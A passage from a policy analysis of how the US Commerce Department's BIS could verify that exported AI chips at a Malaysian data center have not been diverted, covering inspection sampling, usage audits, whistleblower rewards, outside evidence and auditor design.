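With 59 draws, the chance of noticing is 1 − 0.0485, or just over 95%, and with 58 it is slightly under. In a fleet of 1,000, inspectors would need only 57 draws, because they would not draw the same chip twice. Smaller losses require far more draws. If 1% of a large fleet is missing, inspectors need 299 draws for a 95% chance of noticing.

If the Malaysian firm has sent 60 of its 1,000 chips to Shenzhen, a random check of 59 chips will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. But if the firm first reported those 60 as scrapped, and BIS draws from the 940 that remain on the registry, the chance is zero. BIS should instead draw from the chipmaker's list of every chip ever shipped to the firm, and ask for proof whenever the firm says a chip no longer exists.

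The firm also must not learn the numbers early. On average, a sample of 59 would include three or four of the missing chips. A firm with advance notice could bring back those few and leave the rest in Shenzhen, so inspectors should draw the sample after they arrive.

Returning 59 chips from a fleet of 1,000 would equal about 13 years of ordinary replacements at the 0.45% annual rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Their claim that returns would add only a small fraction to the chips data centers already swap out because of faults therefore can't be true of a sample this large. If the chips sit in servers of eight, the request would interrupt about 48 of the firm's 125 servers.

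Returns are more practical in small numbers. Returning one randomly chosen chip a month would have about a 52% chance of exposing the 60 missing chips within a year. An inspection can test 59 chips in place in a single visit.

### Finding out who uses the chips

An audit of customer checks examines whether the seller investigated its buyers properly. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, exporters file a report by a BIS-accredited auditor or data service on each customer above a certain size. Software compares the reports with licenses and shipping records, flags customers with no report, and passes high-risk cases to BIS staff. CNAS (2025), the think tank that produced the 2024 smuggling estimate, also recommends that chip companies require their distributors to make stronger checks, so that responsibility doesn't end at the first sale.

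An audit of the seller's checks can catch a seller that avoided asking questions, but it can't establish whether the answers were true. A careful front company with a plausible owner, office and business plan would pass the seller's check, and the auditor would correctly report that the seller had followed the procedure.

An audit of cloud usage gets closer to the person at the keyboard. The provider gathers its records of which customer used which machines, together with bills and, where available, power readings. It then estimates how much work each customer did:

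computing work = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a customer rents 700 H100s for 30 days and uses 40% of each chip's capacity of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 700, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. If the provider reported 20% use instead, the total would fall by half, and an outsider might not notice. The provider would find it harder to understate the 504,000 chip-hours on the bill, because the customer has a copy.

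Bills can also contradict the registry. The 940 chips on the firm's reduced list could supply at most 676,800 chip-hours in 30 days. If customers paid for 700,000, the firm would be using chips that the registry didn't list.

BIS did not directly regulate cloud access when Avellar and Grunewald wrote in the summer of 2026, so they presented these audits mainly as preparation for future rules. The November limit on Chinese renters has made the audits useful now, though for that limit, how many chips a customer can use at once matters more than its total work over a month.

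A single provider's records may still mislead, because a customer can divide its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Adding up the bills would not be enough to catch a customer that is a front for someone else. Auditors would also have to compare payments and user accounts with the name on the contract.

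Whistleblowers could reveal what the accounts hide. A technician may have packed the chips for Shenzhen, and an accountant may know whose money paid for them. Export Compliance Daily reported that Grunewald and Fist have proposed a BIS whistleblower program. US securities law offers a model, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission pays tipsters 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

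That formula suits large companies better than shells. If BIS collected a $34 million fine from the Malaysian firm, an informant would receive between $3.4 million and $10.2 million. If the firm had already disappeared, the informant would receive nothing. BIS would need to guarantee a minimum reward for information it could confirm, and help foreign employees who risk their jobs or a lawsuit. It would also need staff to read the tips. The program would still produce no tips if everyone who knew about a violation shared in the profits.

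### Traces outside the site

Customs data come from people who may have no connection with the operator, but the data are reliable only if those people describe the goods truthfully. C4ADS found $13.4 million in shipments in trade records, while $510 million worth of Super Micro servers allegedly reached China in a few weeks. The two figures cover different routes, but the contrast suggests that a search of trade records that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence.

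National chip import totals are more useful for deciding where to look. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. He expects the November rule to push smuggling into other countries. A sudden rise in chip imports to a small economy with few data centers would be an early sign of this.

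Electricity use can show whether a building holds roughly the right amount of equipment. An H100 server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1,000 chips need about 1.25 megawatts. Removing 1,000 of 3,000 chips would cut power use by a third, but removing 60 of 1,000 would cut it by only 6%, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects power readings, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, but they come through the operator's machines. The official should therefore ask for the utility's meter readings instead. Satellite images can show whether the building has enough cooling equipment or is still under construction.

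Outsiders sometimes find traces of chips online. In October 2026, the security firm Lava reported finding 32 Nvidia B300 chips through monitoring pages their operators had left open to the internet. The pages had internet addresses in China and displayed each chip's unique identifier, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. BIS could ask Nvidia to match such identifiers with its sales records. If one belonged to a chip that the registry listed in Kuala Lumpur or as scrapped, the official would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. Lava cautioned that traffic might have passed through China while the chips were elsewhere, and that its discovery did not establish a violation. This check would also miss smugglers careful enough to close their monitoring pages to the internet.

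A finished AI model can contain evidence of which chips trained it. Training begins with random numbers, and the number of processors in a chip affects the pattern in which software generates them. A research group called UnemploymentLabs reproduced this process and matched the patterns in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The match disappeared when the group changed the number of processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the method works only on models whose internal numbers are public, and doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules. A match could still give BIS a reason to ask who supplied the developer.

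### Are six approaches really independent?

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches as "largely independent", which allows for some overlap between them. One relies on security features inside the chip, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers.

The claim is reasonable for technical faults. A stolen chip key need not affect a separate monitoring device, and neither affects what an employee tells an investigator. The claim is less convincing for the Malaysian file. If the registry falsely lists 60 chips as scrapped, nobody will request signatures from those chips or attach devices to them. That one error defeats three approaches at once and leaves only those that rely on people.

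If each of the six checks missed 30% of violations independently, about 0.07% of violations would get past all six. A shared cause, such as a secret site with a loyal staff, that defeated all six in 1% of cases would raise this to about 1.07%, roughly 15 times as much.

Baker and colleagues were also considering a different problem, how countries could oversee AI work that uses thousands of chips, where sixty missing chips would matter little. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that many agreements between countries appear verifiable. Some would need no new hardware and others major investment in monitoring equipment, but an official reviewing a license this month has to work with what is already at the site.

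### Where a limited budget should go

The Georgetown study, published by the research center CSET, found that timing checks and physical inspections are the two best ways to verify location, and that timing checks are the more cost-effective of the two. Press reports summarized this as signal-based checks being cheaper, but cost-effectiveness also depends on how well a check works. The study concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine a timing system with a small number of inspections.

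Avellar and Grunewald recommend nearly the same approach, which is to use timing checks continuously and send inspectors or ask for video when something looks wrong. Both recommendations are sound for chips that have moved, but they would not reveal a hidden owner or renter, no matter how many inspections BIS added.

The best check to fund next therefore depends on the site. Suppose the official estimates a 6% chance of a hidden renter at the Malaysian firm and a 2% chance of a colluding operator. A usage audit costs $30,000 and exposes half of hidden renters, while an inspection costs $20,000 and exposes 80% of colluding operators. These figures are illustrative. On average, the audit would find one violation per $1 million spent, and the inspection one per $1.25 million.

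If 60 chips then stop responding, the official might raise the chance of a colluding operator to 10%. An inspection would now cost an average of $250,000 per violation found and should come first. If it finds nothing, repeating it would be a poor use of money, especially if whatever fooled the first inspectors would also fool the second.

A workable order is:

1. **Compare the lists.** Before anyone travels, match the registry with the chipmaker's shipments and the export filings. This is cheap, and every random sample depends on it.
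2. **If chips have never answered, or have stopped, inspect quickly.** In the usual smuggling route that Grunewald described to Transformer, the company that imported the chips soon disappears.
3. **If the chips answer but the owner is new or hard to trace, follow the money and audit the usage.** The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, and ChinaTalk estimates that it supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power.
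4. **If the registry shows unusual scrapping or transfers, ask for the remains or the new holder's chips.** Draw the serial numbers from older records.
5. **If outside evidence contradicts passes at several unrelated sites, audit the chipmaker.** One audit there may explain all of them.

BIS should also reserve some inspections for randomly chosen sites where nothing looks wrong. Otherwise it will learn only about weaknesses that produce warning signs.

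### Who pays and who chooses

BIS doesn't have enough inspectors to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Its design matters because an auditor who depends on the operator for future business has a reason to overlook problems. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

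The companies that profit from the exports should pay for the audits through a fixed fee to BIS with each license. BIS should then pick the auditor at random from its approved list and pay the same amount whatever the auditor finds, so that neither Nvidia nor the Malaysian firm has a say. A second auditor should repeat a small random share of the work, and BIS should remove from the list anyone who missed something obvious. Auditors should also rotate between sites, since familiarity can make visits predictable.

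### Cost, intrusion and consent

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. If each inspection cost an illustrative $20,000, the 370 random inspections of sites with two clean records would cost $7.4 million, about 6% of what BIS's enforcement unit received for 2026. At a site with 1,000 chips, one visit would cost $20 per chip, while each chip is priced at about $34,000. A fixed fee would burden small buyers more, so BIS could charge per chip.

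Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the Chip Security Act was not a viable solution and risked doing more harm than good. Nvidia's later deployment of tracking software weakens the claim that companies can't track chips, though it doesn't show that the results are reliable. The risk of harm is a good reason to begin with a few high-risk places and measure how often honest firms fail the checks.

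Data center operators may also object that auditors could see their customers' secrets. An identity test doesn't require access to a customer's data or models, and inspectors can work while a machine is idle. Usage audits reveal more, because even a bill shows who the customer is and how much they buy. Avellar and Grunewald would limit these audits to customers above a certain size in high-risk places. Auditors could keep the detailed records and send BIS only the totals and any suspicious cases.

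Getting the host state's consent is harder. BIS can make access a condition of the license for the firm's 2,000 new chips, but the firm can't consent on Malaysia's behalf to American officials working there. If BIS has to notify the Malaysian government before each visit, someone may warn the operator. The two governments could agree on a period for inspections without naming the sites, and Malaysian inspectors could take part in the inspections or do them alone.

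Malaysia may want this information too. It is considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair*. But it also wants the investment that data centers bring, so it might not check closely. Cooperation would also have to go both ways. Singapore says it received only limited help from US authorities when it investigated chip and server sales.

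The November rule gives host countries another reasonable complaint. McGuire points out that the rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies doesn't apply inside the United States, and expects those companies to move from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. Washington could more easily ask for usage audits in Malaysia if it required the same audits at home.
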